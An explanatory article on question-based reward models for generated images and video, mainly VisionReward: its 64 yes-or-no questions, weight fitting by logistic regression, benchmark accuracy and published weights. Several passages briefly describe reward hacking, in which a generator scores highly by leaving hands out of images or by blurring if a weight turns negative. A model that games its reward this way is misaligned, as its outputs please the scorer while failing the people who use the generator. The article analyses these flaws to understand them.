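# Checklist-Based Reward Models for Generated Images and Video

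## What a question-based reward model is

A reward model scores the output of another model. For an image or video generator, it takes a text prompt and the picture or clip the generator made from it, and returns a number that should be higher when people would like the result better. Most reward models return the number without reasons. A question-based reward model answers a list of explicit questions about the picture or clip, such as "Does the ball keep its shape?", and adds up the answers.

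### What the score is for

The simplest use of a reward model is to rank several samples generated for the same prompt and keep the best one. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM-Video*, tested this on three open video generators, keeping the best of eight clips. The clips chosen by their reward model had total scores 0.27 to 1.01 points higher on VBench, an automatic benchmark for generated video, than the clips chosen by the strongest competing reward model.

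Developers also use the score to choose training pairs. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025), a generator makes several outputs for a prompt, and the reward model compares them in pairs, picking a winner and a loser from each. It then scores every output individually. The highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser become one training pair.

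Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a generator on such pairs. It makes the generator favor the chosen sample over the rejected one more strongly than a frozen copy of the original generator does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method for language models. DPO needs no further scoring once the pairs exist.

Online reinforcement learning uses the reward model throughout training. The generator makes new samples, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the better ones more likely. In *Flow-GRPO*, the image method of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), a sample is better if it scores above the average of a group made from the same prompt. Every update needs fresh samples from the current generator, which is one reason *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this approach as resource-intensive.

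A flaw in the reward model does more damage in training than in ranking. In ranking, it leads to a bad choice of one clip, but training can repeatedly push a generator toward outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, which is called reward hacking.

### One number, learned from comparisons

The usual reward model is a scalar preference model. Developers show people two images or clips for the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. They then train a neural network end to end to give each image or clip a single score that agrees with those choices, without specifying the criteria for the score.

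The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two items, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs.

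These models can be trained on a great deal of data. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trained one on about 5 million human votes. Reward models also seem to learn more from comparisons than from ratings. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had the same annotators compare pairs of videos and rate each video from 1 to 5. Reward models trained on the comparisons did better than those trained on the ratings at every amount of data tested. The paper's explanation is that annotators can still see a difference between two videos they would rate the same.

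A scalar preference model gives no reason for its score. It combines prompt fidelity, anatomy, lighting and motion into one number, and Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoRubric-T2I* that such a score can miss errors like a wrong object count or a missing attribute. The survey *Video Generation Models* by Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) describes splitting preference into several quality dimensions as a central direction in video reward modeling. Question-based reward models split preference much more finely.

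### Questions, a judge and a sum

A question-based reward model has three parts. The first is the list of questions, which can be the same for every output or depend on the prompt. In VisionReward, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ask the same 64 yes-or-no questions about each video. For one part of its assessment, FIRM-Video uses a language model to break each prompt into separate visible requirements and turn each one into a question.

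The second part is the judge, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and replies in text. It answers every question. A "yes" usually counts as 1 and a "no" as 0, but Kao and colleagues use the probability that the judge assigns to "yes", which keeps some of the judge's uncertainty.

The third part is the rule that combines the answers. In the standard form it is a weighted sum:

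r = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here aᵢ is the answer to question i and wᵢ is its weight. Designers can set all the weights equal, which makes the score the share of questions answered "yes", or they can assign the weights by judgment. FIRM-Video uses a language model to rate the importance of each prompt requirement from 1 to 5, then divides each rating by the total to get its weight. With ratings of 5, 3 and 2, a clip that meets only the first and third requirements scores 0.7.

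The remaining option is to learn the weights from human choices, since criteria that look sensible may not match what people prefer. Kao and colleagues report that VLM judges given ordinary instructions can do up to 10% worse than learned scalar models on two standard sets of human image preferences.

Learning the weights takes very little machinery. Put the weighted sum into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the difference between two scores becomes a weighted sum of differences between answers:

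P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ), where dᵢ = aᵢ(A) − aᵢ(B).

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The inputs are the differences dᵢ, and the outcome is whether the person chose A. There is no constant term, because anything added to both scores cancels. With yes-or-no answers, each difference is 1, 0 or −1. A question with the same answer for both clips has no effect on that comparison.

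### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "a dog catches a ball" and the reward model asks whether the dog catches the ball, whether the dog keeps its shape, and whether the picture is sharp. Also suppose people have compared the two clips in each of 300 pairs, and the pairs fall into three groups of 100.

- In the first group the two clips differ only in the catch. People chose the clip with the catch 75 times, which is odds of 3 to 1. The first weight is therefore the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10.
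- In the second group one clip has the catch but a distorted dog, and the other has an intact dog but no catch. People chose the catch 60 times, odds of 1.5 to 1, so the first weight must exceed the second by 0.41. That makes the second weight 0.69.
- In the last group only sharpness differs. People chose the sharp clip 55 times, and the third weight comes out at 0.20.

Logistic regression on the 300 pairs gives exactly these weights. They then score any new clip:

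| Question | Weight | Clip A | Clip B | Clip C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the dog catch the ball? | 1.10 | yes | no | no |
| Does the dog keep its shape? | 0.69 | no | yes | yes |
| Is the picture sharp? | 0.20 | yes | yes | no |
| **Score** | | **1.30** | **0.89** | **0.69** |

Clip A leads clip C by 0.61, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(0.61), about 65%. None of the 300 pairs had this combination of differences. The prediction depends on the effects being additive, meaning that sharpness is worth 0.20 whether or not the dog catches anything. If people care about sharpness only when the content is right, a plain sum cannot represent that preference.

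The usual test of a reward model is preference accuracy, the share of human-judged pairs in which it ranks the preferred item higher. Guessing gives 50% if there are no ties. The toy model agrees with 75, 60 and 55 choices in the three groups, or 190 out of 300 (63%). No other weights could do better on these pairs, because every pair within a group has the same differences between answers, so the model has to rank the same side higher all 100 times. Some of the other 110 choices may be noise or a matter of taste. Others may reflect something visible in the clips that none of the three questions covers, which a scalar preference model could in principle learn to use.

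Reported accuracies also depend on whether ties, the pairs that people judged equally good, are counted. Xu and colleagues report that VideoScore, an earlier video reward model, scores 47.8% on the GenAI-Bench test set with ties counted and 71.4% with ties dropped. Accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the papers treat ties the same way.

### Earlier forms of the idea

The general form predates its use for generated images. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) studied models that first predict attributes named by people and then compute the final output from those attributes alone. They write the prediction as f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to the attributes and f maps the attributes to the output. In a question-based reward model, the judge is g and the weighted sum is f. Koh and colleagues cite earlier versions from 2009 for recognizing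 faces and animals. End-to-end neural networks soon overtook these in accuracy, and Koh and colleagues wanted to see whether that loss of accuracy was necessary.

The answer differed between their two tasks. For grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 10 clinical signs, the best bottleneck models had a slightly lower error than an ordinary end-to-end network (0.418 against 0.441 on the grading scale). For naming bird species from 112 attributes such as wing color, the end-to-end network was wrong 17.5% of the time, compared with about 24% for bottleneck models that learned the attributes separately from the final step. Training both steps together, which lets the attributes shift a little to help the final answer, reduced the error to 19.9%.

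One likely reason for the contrast is that radiologists use those same clinical signs to assign the grade, so the list leaves little out. There is no such official list of what people like in video. Question-based reward models with learned weights generally follow the stricter procedure, in which the judge is fixed before the weights are fitted to its answers.

In return, a person can correct the model's intermediate answers. If the judge has wrongly called the dog in clip A distorted, changing that one answer raises the score from 1.30 to 1.99. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections improved accuracy substantially, but they warn that editing an attribute means little when the model predicts it badly. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced attribute predictions back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. A judge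 could fail in a similar way, for instance by answering a question about realistic motion based on how sharp the picture is.

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023), Go, Kruszewski and colleagues described an early example of regression over answered questions for text. They prompted a language model to score each response on 13 features, including factuality, readability and bias, and added the response's length. They then fitted a logistic regression with 14 coefficients to the differences between paired responses. For comparison, they fine-tuned a standard preference model from Flan-T5-XL, one of the two language models they used to score features.

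Each reward model then picked the best of 16 responses, and another language model, Claude 2, compared the pick with a random response from the same 16. With Flan-T5-XL scoring the features, the compositional model's pick won 74% of the time on one dataset, against 59% for the standard model. On the other dataset, the compositional model won 58% of the time and the standard model 56%, which is too close to tell them apart given the reported errors. Because Claude 2 judged the responses instead of people, even the larger gap is indirect evidence about human preference.

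The compositional model was also more robust, which may matter more. Go and colleagues trained each kind of model twice, on separate halves of the data, and used one copy to pick the best of up to 256 responses. As the number of candidates grew, the standard copies' scores for the chosen response moved further apart, while the compositional copies' scores stayed much closer. With only 14 coefficients, the compositional model is less able to fit noise in its training data.

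A later paper, *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025), replaces the fixed weights with weights that depend on the prompt, so correctness, for example, can count for more in one request than in another.

### The trade

Basing a reward model's score on named questions may let a person see which answer moved the score, correct that answer, or change its weight. The weights may also need few human comparisons. However, the score misses whatever the questions leave out, and it suffers when the judge makes mistakes. For generated images, *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares a model that predicts attributes and then adds them up with one that predicts people's ratings directly from the image and prompt.

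Checklist judges can also require a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues' procedure passes each video through several large models, which they considered too much computation to repeat for every video. They ran it once over about 29,000 videos and trained a smaller model to reproduce its scores along with written explanations. The smaller model was nearly as accurate, differing from human ratings by 0.78 points on average on a five-point scale, compared with 0.73 for the full procedure. But it produces each score in a single pass without going through a checklist, so nobody can recompute the score from a set of answers.

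## VisionReward: 64 yes-or-no questions about a video

VisionReward closely follows the standard form of a question-based reward model, with a fixed list of questions and weights learned from human choices. Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) released it in December 2024, and it appeared in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2026. The image and video versions have separate judges, questions and weights.

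One example in the paper uses the prompt "A child is eating pizza". VisionReward gives the first of two clips 3.71 and the second 2.91. The gap comes partly from two questions, whether the movement is smooth and whether the details are fairly refined. The judge answers "yes" to both for the first clip and "no" to both for the second. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.80 means about a 69% chance that a person prefers the first clip. VideoScore, the earlier video reward model, scores the second clip higher.

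Xu and colleagues sort the 64 video questions into nine dimensions:

| Dimension | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the prompt | 4 | Does the video meet most of the requirements stated in the text? |
| Composition | 2 | Does the composition have no obvious flaws? |
| Quality | 14 | Are the colors beautiful? |
| Fidelity | 9 | Is the object's movement completely realistic? |
| Safety | 4 | Is the video content safe? |
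| Stability | 12 | Is the camera stable? |
| Preservation | 7 | Is the shape of the object perfectly maintained throughout the video? |
| Dynamic | 8 | Is the object's motion highly dynamic? |
| Physics | 4 | Does it fully comply with the laws of physics? |

Only the four alignment questions mention the prompt. The other 60 and their weights are the same for every clip, so the judge has to assess whether the motion is "highly dynamic" even when the user asked for a still lake.

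The image version has five dimensions and, by the paper's count, 61 questions. Only 60 are distinct, because "Is there lighting and shadow?" appears under two headings.

### From graded labels to yes-or-no answers

The human annotators did not answer 64 questions about each clip. They judged 20 narrower aspects, such as clarity, color and camera stability, and for each one they picked an option from a short scale. Xu and colleagues then converted each choice into yes-or-no answers. Clarity has five options, which become four questions, shortened here:

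| Annotator's choice | Very clear? | Clear? | Not blurry? | Not completely blurry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very clear | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Clear | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Normal | no | no | yes | yes |
| Blurry | no | no | no | yes |
| Completely blurry | no | no | no | no |

Each question corresponds to a point on the scale. A clip gets a "yes" if the annotator rated it at that point or higher, and a "no" otherwise. Some questions are oddly worded because a "yes" always has to indicate a better clip, so "blurry" and "completely blurry" are worded as flaws the clip avoids.

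The conversion is also why the dataset has about 5 million answers, 3 million for images and 2 million for videos. If annotators made one choice per aspect for each of the 81,000 items, they would have made only about 1.5 million choices.

Splitting a scale into yes-or-no questions lets the steps differ in size. Suppose the four clarity weights, from "very clear" to "not completely blurry", are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6. A completely blurry clip then gets 0, a blurry one 0.6, a normal one 1.0, a clear one 1.1 and a very clear one 1.2. Removing blur raises the score much more than adding extra sharpness does. A single rating from 1 to 5 multiplied by one weight could not represent this, because every step would add the same amount.

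A small drawback is that the trained judge can give contradictory answers. Human labels converted from one choice are always consistent with each other, but the judge answers the four questions separately, so it can answer yes to whether a clip is very clear and no to whether it is clear.

The 48,000 images came in equal parts from three public collections of generated images with human preferences: ImageRewardDB, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. For video, Xu and colleagues started with VidProM, a large collection of real users' prompts, and used a language model to tidy the wording and discard fragments. Three open generators (CogVideoX, VideoCrafter2 and OpenSora) made 30,000 clips from the remaining 10,000 prompts. Another 3,000 clips are real footage, which presumably gave the judge examples of correct physics and anatomy.

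A specialized company supplied the annotators, trained them, selected the qualified ones and inspected their work. The instructions included more than 10 examples for each judgment. Xu and colleagues report that annotators agreed on 89.29% of the yes-or-no answers for images and 89.33% for videos.

That is good agreement for judgments like "Is the composition aesthetically pleasing?", but converting the original choices into yes-or-no answers makes agreement look higher. If one annotator calls a clip "very clear" and another calls it "clear", they chose different options but still agree on three of the four clarity questions.

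### Questions about things that are not there

The question "Are the human hands perfect?" has no sensible answer for a picture of a mountain. If the judge answers "no", the picture loses points for bad hands even though it shows no hands. If the judge answers "yes", the picture gains points, and a generator could raise its reward by leaving people out.

Xu and colleagues deal with this by adding a question about presence, "Are there human hands in the image?", and counting the other hand questions only if the answer is "yes". They call this a mask. The image version has five masks, for bodies, faces, hands, backgrounds and lighting. The video version has two presence questions, about lighting and lettering, but gives them ordinary weights, so a clip can score slightly higher just for containing letters.

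How a mask affects the score depends on how the system turns answers into numbers, and the two versions of the paper differ on this. The first counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1, while the AAAI version counts them as 1 and 0. Without masks, both codings give the same ranking, because one is a stretched and shifted copy of the other. But suppose a mask drops the hand questions from the sum, so they contribute 0. With 1 and −1, a picture without hands gets a hand score midway between that of a picture with perfect hands and that of one with terrible hands, while with 1 and 0 it gets the same hand score as the picture with terrible hands.

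### Training the judge

The judges are fine-tuned versions of two open VLMs, CogVLM2 for images and CogVLM2-Video for video. The released video judge, VisionReward-Video, has 13 billion parameters.

The raw labels would have made poor training data. For most aspects, annotators placed most items near the middle of the scale and few at either end. Very few clips are completely blurry, for example, so a judge could answer "yes" to "Is it not completely blurry?" without looking at the clip and almost always be right.

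Xu and colleagues therefore balanced the examples for each question, discarding the surplus until "yes" and "no" were about equally common. This left 97,680 of roughly 3 million image answers for training, and 89,473 of roughly 2 million video answers, an average of about 1,600 examples per image question and 1,400 per video question. Each judge was trained for 1,500 steps with 64 examples per step, or 96,000 examples in total, which is about one pass through its data.

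Training the judge on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers probably makes it report too many serious faults in borderline cases, because such faults are rare in practice. The next stage can partly correct for this because it fits the weights to the judge's own answers, including the wrong ones. A question that the judge answers badly will tend to get a small weight.

The fine-tuned judge answers every image question except whether the image matches its prompt. For that, Xu and colleagues use VQAScore, an existing measure of how well an image fits a text. That question has by far the largest weight in the image version. For video, they trained the judge directly on the questions about matching the prompt.

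### Fitting the weights

With the judge fixed, logistic regression fits the weights to pairs of items that people had compared. The image version uses 44,000 pairs, 24,000 from HPDv2 and 20,000 from ImageRewardDB. The video version uses only 1,795 pairs, about 28 for each weight. Xu and colleagues collected the video pairs themselves, using VidProM prompts and the same three generators as before.

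An ordinary regression gave some questions negative weights, even though the designers worded the questions so that "yes" should be the better answer. A negative weight on "Is it not blurry?" would make a clip score higher for being blurry, and a generator trained on that score could learn to blur its output.

Xu and colleagues attribute the negative weights to correlation among the answers. The answers to "Is it clear?" and "Is it not blurry?" usually change together from one clip to the next. When they do, only the sum of their two weights can be estimated. If the sum is 0.5, weights of 0.3 and 0.2 fit those pairs of clips exactly as well as 0.9 and −0.4. The individual weights therefore depend on the few pairs where only one of the answers changes, and a little noise in those pairs can push one weight below zero.

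Their solution is to fit the weights step by step and rule out negative values along the way:

1. For a pair of clips, compute the differences d between their answers and the predicted probability p that people prefer the first clip.
2. Change the weights by −α(p − y)d. Here y is 1 if people preferred the first clip and 0 if they preferred the second, and α is a small step size.
3. Set any negative weight to zero.
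4. Keep going through the pairs until the weights barely change.

If the current weights give the first clip a 60% chance of being chosen and people did choose it, p − y is −0.4. The update then adds 0.4α to the weight of every question answered "yes" for the first clip and "no" for the second, and subtracts the same amount from the weight of every question with the opposite answers.

Removing negative weights during the fit works better than deleting them afterwards. In the clarity example, deleting the −0.4 at the end would leave a weight of 0.9 for a true effect of 0.5. Removing it during the fit lets the remaining weight fall back toward 0.5. A weight set to zero can also become positive later in the fit if the data support it.

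The resulting weights are easier to justify but harder to interpret. A question may have a weight of zero only because a similar question already accounts for its effect, and 35 of the 64 video weights end at zero. The rule also assumes that "yes" is always better. Xu and colleagues describe the correlations between answers and preferences as positive, but their table shows slightly negative correlations for all eight questions about how much the objects and the camera move. If people do prefer clips with less movement, these weights cannot reflect that preference.

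The weighted answers within each dimension, such as stability or physics, add up to a subtotal, and the nine subtotals add up to the total score. Xu and colleagues also use the subtotals when they train generators.

### MonetBench

To test the model, Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called MonetBench, with about 1,000 image prompts and 1,000 video prompts. They wanted prompts that resembled real ones without copying them. They first gathered 4,038 image prompts from the three image collections and 13,342 usable video prompts from VidProM, and had a language model sort them by content and type of difficulty. Video content includes human activity, animals and physical phenomena, and the difficulties include camera movement, spatial relationships and logical consistency.

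The language model then wrote new prompts in the same proportions, each time using four randomly chosen real prompts as examples. One illustrative prompt is "A glass shattering in slow motion." Two filters removed new prompts that were too similar to others in wording or meaning.

For the preference test, the image generator SDXL made 500 pairs of images, and CogVideoX, VideoCrafter2 and OpenSora made 1,000 pairs of videos. Annotators rated which side of each pair they preferred on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference, and the average rating became the label.

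### How often it agrees with people

Xu and colleagues also used two outside test sets, HPDv2 for images and GenAI-Bench for video. Four of the competing methods are scalar preference models built for images: ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS. Only VideoScore was built specifically for video. The other three are VQAScore and two general-purpose VLMs, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini. All eight date from 2023 and 2024, and other groups have since tested VisionReward against newer models.

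The table gives preference accuracy in percent. Ties are left out of the last three columns.

| Reward model | HPDv2 images | MonetBench images | GenAI-Bench video | MonetBench video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0 | 56.5 | 72.1 | 58.4 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 57.6 | **75.4** | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 73.0 | 62.5 |
| MPS | **83.5** | 50.7 | 67.6 | 58.9 |
| VQAScore | 69.7 | 56.5 | 68.0 | 59.5 |
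| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 52.7 | 54.3 | 48.3 |
| Gemini | 60.7 | 55.1 | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| VideoScore | 76.8 | 52.5 | 71.4 | 54.9 |
| VisionReward | 81.7 | **59.5** | 74.4 | **72.1** |

On the two outside test sets, VisionReward scores slightly below the best scalar model, trailing MPS by 1.8 points on HPDv2 and PickScore by 1 point on GenAI-Bench. That is a small loss of accuracy for a model whose score anyone can recompute from a list of answers.

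VisionReward leads on both halves of MonetBench, but its lead on images could be due to chance. It beats PickScore there by 1.9 points, and with at most 500 pairs, each accuracy can vary by about 2 points by chance.

The video result is much stronger, with a 9.6-point lead over HPSv2, the best rival. When ties are counted, the lead shrinks to 4.7 points, with VisionReward at 64.0% and HPSv2 at 59.3%. The paper's abstract reports a 17.2-point lead because it compares VisionReward with VideoScore, a weaker rival that did worse on this test than all four scalar image models.

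Xu and colleagues attribute the lead to clip length. GenAI-Bench videos last at most 2 seconds, so a model that judges single frames misses little. MonetBench videos last 6 seconds, which leaves more time for objects to change shape or move in impossible ways. The explanation is plausible because most of the competing models were image models that could not judge motion.

VisionReward's lead could also come from familiarity with the generators. The three that made the MonetBench videos also made nearly all the clips used to train the judge and all the pairs used to set the video weights. The prompts for both the benchmark and the training data originally came from VidProM. VisionReward had therefore been trained on thousands of examples of the faults these generators produce, while its rivals had been trained on other data. Clip length and familiarity both favor VisionReward on MonetBench,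 and this comparison cannot separate their effects. A set of 6-second clips from unfamiliar generators would better test how far the advantage carries over.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of VisionReward's accuracy comes from asking questions, because VisionReward differs from its rivals in its base model and training labels as well as its checklist. The closest to a controlled comparison in the table is with VQAScore, which supplies one of VisionReward's image answers. VQAScore alone gets 69.7% on HPDv2. The full image version of VisionReward, with the other questions and learned weights, gets 81.7%, so the rest of the checklist adds 12 percentage points on that benchmark.

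### More questions, more pairs

In the first of two further experiments, Xu and colleagues varied the number of questions and measured accuracy on GenAI-Bench. Accuracy rose as they added questions, and it stayed high when they removed the smallest weights from the full regression. The rise could be because a longer list covers new aspects of a video or because it divides the same aspects into finer steps. The accuracy after removing the smallest weights suggests that a fair number of questions add little once the others are included.

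The second experiment varied the number of human comparisons used to fit the weights and measured accuracy on HPDv2 images. Xu and colleagues got 77.6% with 200 pairs and 81.3% with 4,000. Their main result, from 44,000 pairs, is 81.7%, so 11 times as much data added 0.4 percentage points.

With only the first 200 pairs, or about three comparisons per question, the result is already level with GPT-4o and about 2 points below PickScore. The ban on negative weights probably helps, since it rules out many strange combinations of weights that would fit a small sample by chance. The experiment covers only images, but it somewhat eases the concern that 1,795 video pairs are too few.

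VisionReward needs a lot of human labor. Fitting the weights takes little data because the judge has already been trained on 5 million yes-or-no answers. By the paper's count, the dataset behind MPS has 2.4 million annotations and the one behind Pick-a-Pic has 0.6 million. A developer who later wants to refit the weights to a different group of users might be able to do so with only a few hundred new comparisons, without retraining the judge.

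### Stated limits

Xu and colleagues say the video judge is limited to clips of up to 6 seconds at 4 frames per second, so it receives at most 24 frames, a quarter of a second apart. A flicker that lasts a tenth of a second can fall between two frames, even though 12 of the questions are about stability. A user would presumably have to cut a longer clip into pieces or sample fewer frames per second.

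The other limit is that the judge answers "yes" or "no" without first writing out what it sees or how it reasons. This matters little for "Are the colors beautiful?", but "Does it fully comply with the laws of physics?" requires checking every object throughout the clip. When the answer is "no", the user doesn't find out which object broke which law.

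## What VisionReward's published weights reveal

Xu and colleagues published the weight of every question in VisionReward, along with the judge's accuracy on that question and the correlation between its answers and people's preferences. Accuracy is how often the judge's answer matched the annotators' on 1,209 images and 1,000 videos outside its training data. They comment on few of these numbers, so most of the totals and explanations that follow are inferences from the tables.

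### Where the weight lies

A clip that got a "yes" on all 64 video questions would score 6.277. The dimensions contribute very unequally to that maximum:

| Dimension | Questions | Questions with weight above zero | Total weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the prompt | 4 | 3 | 2.348 | 37% |
| Fidelity | 9 | 6 | 1.207 | 19% |
| Preservation | 7 | 5 | 0.864 | 14% |
| Quality | 14 | 7 | 0.819 | 13% |
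| Stability | 12 | 3 | 0.421 | 7% |
| Physics | 4 | 1 | 0.394 | 6% |
| Dynamic | 8 | 2 | 0.164 | 3% |
| Composition | 2 | 2 | 0.060 | 1% |
| Safety | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The number of questions in a dimension is a poor guide to its importance. Stability has three times as many questions as alignment but less than a fifth of the weight.

The weights for alignment are very uneven. Annotators rated what share of the prompt's requirements a clip met, on a five-level scale. Moving from below 40% to 40–60% adds 1.142 to the score, but moving from there to 60–80% adds nothing. Reaching 80–100% adds 0.252, and meeting every requirement adds another 0.954. People probably do care about the step with no weight, and the answer to the question for that step correlates with their preferences at 0.281.

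Two of the dimension names are misleading, given their weights. In the physics dimension, the three questions about obeying physical laws have zero weight. All of the weight is on "Is the video content part of the physical world?", which seems to separate ordinary scenes from fantasy. A video of a glass falling upward in a normal kitchen could therefore get the full physics subtotal, while a cartoon that the user asked for could get none. With everything else equal, a "yes" to that question raises a video's predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 60%.

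The dynamic subtotal has a similar problem. All four questions about how much the objects move have a weight of zero, so the subtotal depends only on camera movement. A video of a galloping horse and a video of a statue get the same dynamic subtotal if the camera moves the same way.

Of the 64 video questions, 35 have no weight, so a user who needs only the total score could ask the judge only the other 29 and get the same result. The image checklist seems harder to shorten. In an experiment on HPDv2 images, Xu and colleagues got 78.9% preference accuracy with 32 questions and 81.7% with the full list.

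The weights also change the explanation of the pizza example, in which one clip outscored another by 0.80 and the judge's answers differed on smooth movement and relatively refined details. The question about refined details has a weight of zero, and the two questions about smooth movement have a combined weight of 0.026. Unless the example used different weights, nearly all of the 0.80 must have come from other answers, and a reader who saw only the highlighted questions would misunderstand why the first clip won.

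### Prompt against motion

The weights show how VisionReward trades one quality against another. Suppose clip A meets every requirement in the prompt but its objects move unrealistically, while clip B meets most of the requirements and its objects move realistically. Suppose also that the judge answers every other weighted question the same way for both clips.

| Question | Weight | Clip A | Clip B |
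|---|---|---|---|
| Does it meet all the requirements? | 0.954 | yes | no |
| Is the movement completely realistic? | 0.439 | no | yes |

Clip A, which follows the prompt, leads by 0.954 − 0.439 = 0.515. VisionReward therefore predicts that a person would choose it with probability σ(0.515), or about 63%.

Very refined details add 0.429 to a clip's score. If clip B has them and clip A doesn't, clip A's lead shrinks to 0.086 and its predicted chance of being preferred falls to 52%. If clip B also has very stable image quality, which adds 0.269, clip B moves ahead and clip A's chance falls to 45%.

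How badly clip A moves doesn't directly affect its score, because the milder question, whether the movement is free of obvious realism issues, has a weight of zero. A slightly stiff walk and a walk with the legs passing through each other both lose 0.439, although the worse one may also lose points for the object's shape.

### Why a zero weight doesn't mean indifference

It would be easy to conclude from the zeros that people don't care whether a clip is clear, safe or physically correct. The correlations show why that would be a mistake:

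| Question | Judge's accuracy | Correlation with preference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it clear? (question 41) | 51.0% | 0.290 | 0.000 |
| Are the details relatively refined? | 62.3% | 0.331 | 0.000 |
| Are the details very refined? | 73.0% | 0.324 | 0.429 |
| Is the image quality very stable? | 43.1% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| Does it fully comply with the laws of physics? | 36.6% | 0.254 | 0.000 |
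| Is the content part of the physical world? | 86.6% | 0.231 | 0.394 |
| Is the object's motion highly dynamic? | 78.0% | −0.079 | 0.000 |
| Is the camera motion highly dynamic? | 86.9% | −0.054 | 0.112 |
| Is the video content safe? | 92.8% | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A question's correlation measures whether people tend to prefer clips that get a "yes", whatever else differs between the clips, while its weight measures how much a "yes" adds to the score when all the other answers stay the same. Question 41, on clarity, has a correlation of 0.290 because people tend to prefer clear clips. But clear clips usually have refined details too, so clarity may add little once the regression has accounted for those details.

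All four clarity questions in VisionReward have zero weight, while "Are the details very refined?" has a weight of 0.429, the second-largest outside alignment. If answers about clarity and refinement usually change together, the regression could assign all the weight to refinement even if everyone had chosen based on clarity alone. Some of the 0.429 may therefore reflect clarity.

The safety questions probably have zero weight for a different reason. Their correlations are all exactly 0.000, as they would be if the judge had answered "yes" for every clip in the preference data, and an answer that never varies can't help predict a choice. The weights therefore don't show how people would react to a harmful video, and VisionReward would not subtract anything from such a video's score for being harmful.

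For object motion, a third possible explanation is that weights can't be negative. All four correlations are slightly negative, so a zero weight could reflect either a mild dislike of movement or no effect.

Camera motion has the opposite pattern, with a negative correlation and a positive weight for "Is the camera motion highly dynamic?" One possible reason is that clips with a lot of camera movement also tend to have more distortion, which people dislike. Among clips with equal distortion, people may slightly favor the moving camera. If so, both numbers are correct, but they can't be used interchangeably because the correlation includes the effect of distortion and the weight doesn't.

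Chance also affects which video weights are zero, because the weights come from only 1,795 pairs. If a question's answers differed in half of those pairs and didn't overlap with any other question's, its weight would have a standard error (the typical variation from one sample to another) of about 0.07. Overlap makes the error larger. Eight of the 29 weights above zero are smaller than 0.07, so a new set of pairs could easily produce a different list of zeros.

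### Half of the image score comes from VQAScore

In the image version, alignment with the prompt has a weight of 2.354, about half of the total. VisionReward measures this alignment with VQAScore, the method introduced in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024).

VQAScore inserts the whole prompt into one question, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no." It gives the question and the image to a VLM and uses the probability the VLM assigns to "Yes" as the score.

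This works well enough to improve generated images without any training. *GenAI-Bench* (2024), a different work from the video test set of the same name, used VQAScore to choose the best of several images for each prompt. Choosing from nine images significantly raised human ratings of how well the images matched their prompts, and choosing from three was enough to improve SDXL's ratings.

But VQAScore is a single learned score. If the prompt is "three red cups to the left of a sleeping cat" and the score is 0.4, the user can't tell whether the count, the color, the position or the cat is wrong. The image version of VisionReward therefore lacks a detailed breakdown of alignment, its most important judgment, even though it has one for the smaller judgments. The video version is better here because it divides alignment into four steps, but these don't show which requirement is missing either.

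VQAScore has about half the weight, but it may not have half the influence on the ranking, because a large weight may partly compensate for small differences between the scores it multiplies. Different yes-or-no answers always differ by a full point, while two VQAScores might be 0.7 and 0.8. If VisionReward uses the probability without rounding it, that difference changes the total by only 0.235.

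### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Xu and colleagues call VisionReward interpretable, which could mean that anyone can recompute the score, that each answer reflects the property named in its question, or that the weights show why people prefer one clip to another. The tables support some of these claims much better than others.

Anyone with the table and the judge's answers to a video can recompute the score by adding up the weights of the questions answered "yes". The result depends on how the answers are coded. The 63% in the example assumes that "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, as in the AAAI version. If the weights belong with the first version's coding of 1 and −1, every score difference doubles and the example gives 74%.

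It is less clear whether the judge's answers measure what the questions ask. The judge matched the annotators on "Does it fully comply with the laws of physics?" only 36.6% of the time, so reversing every answer would have been right 63.4% of the time. At the other extreme, it was right 93.5% of the time about whether an object's shape was "not chaotic" throughout the video. But few clips are likely to be chaotic from start to finish, so a judge that always answered "yes" might do about as well.

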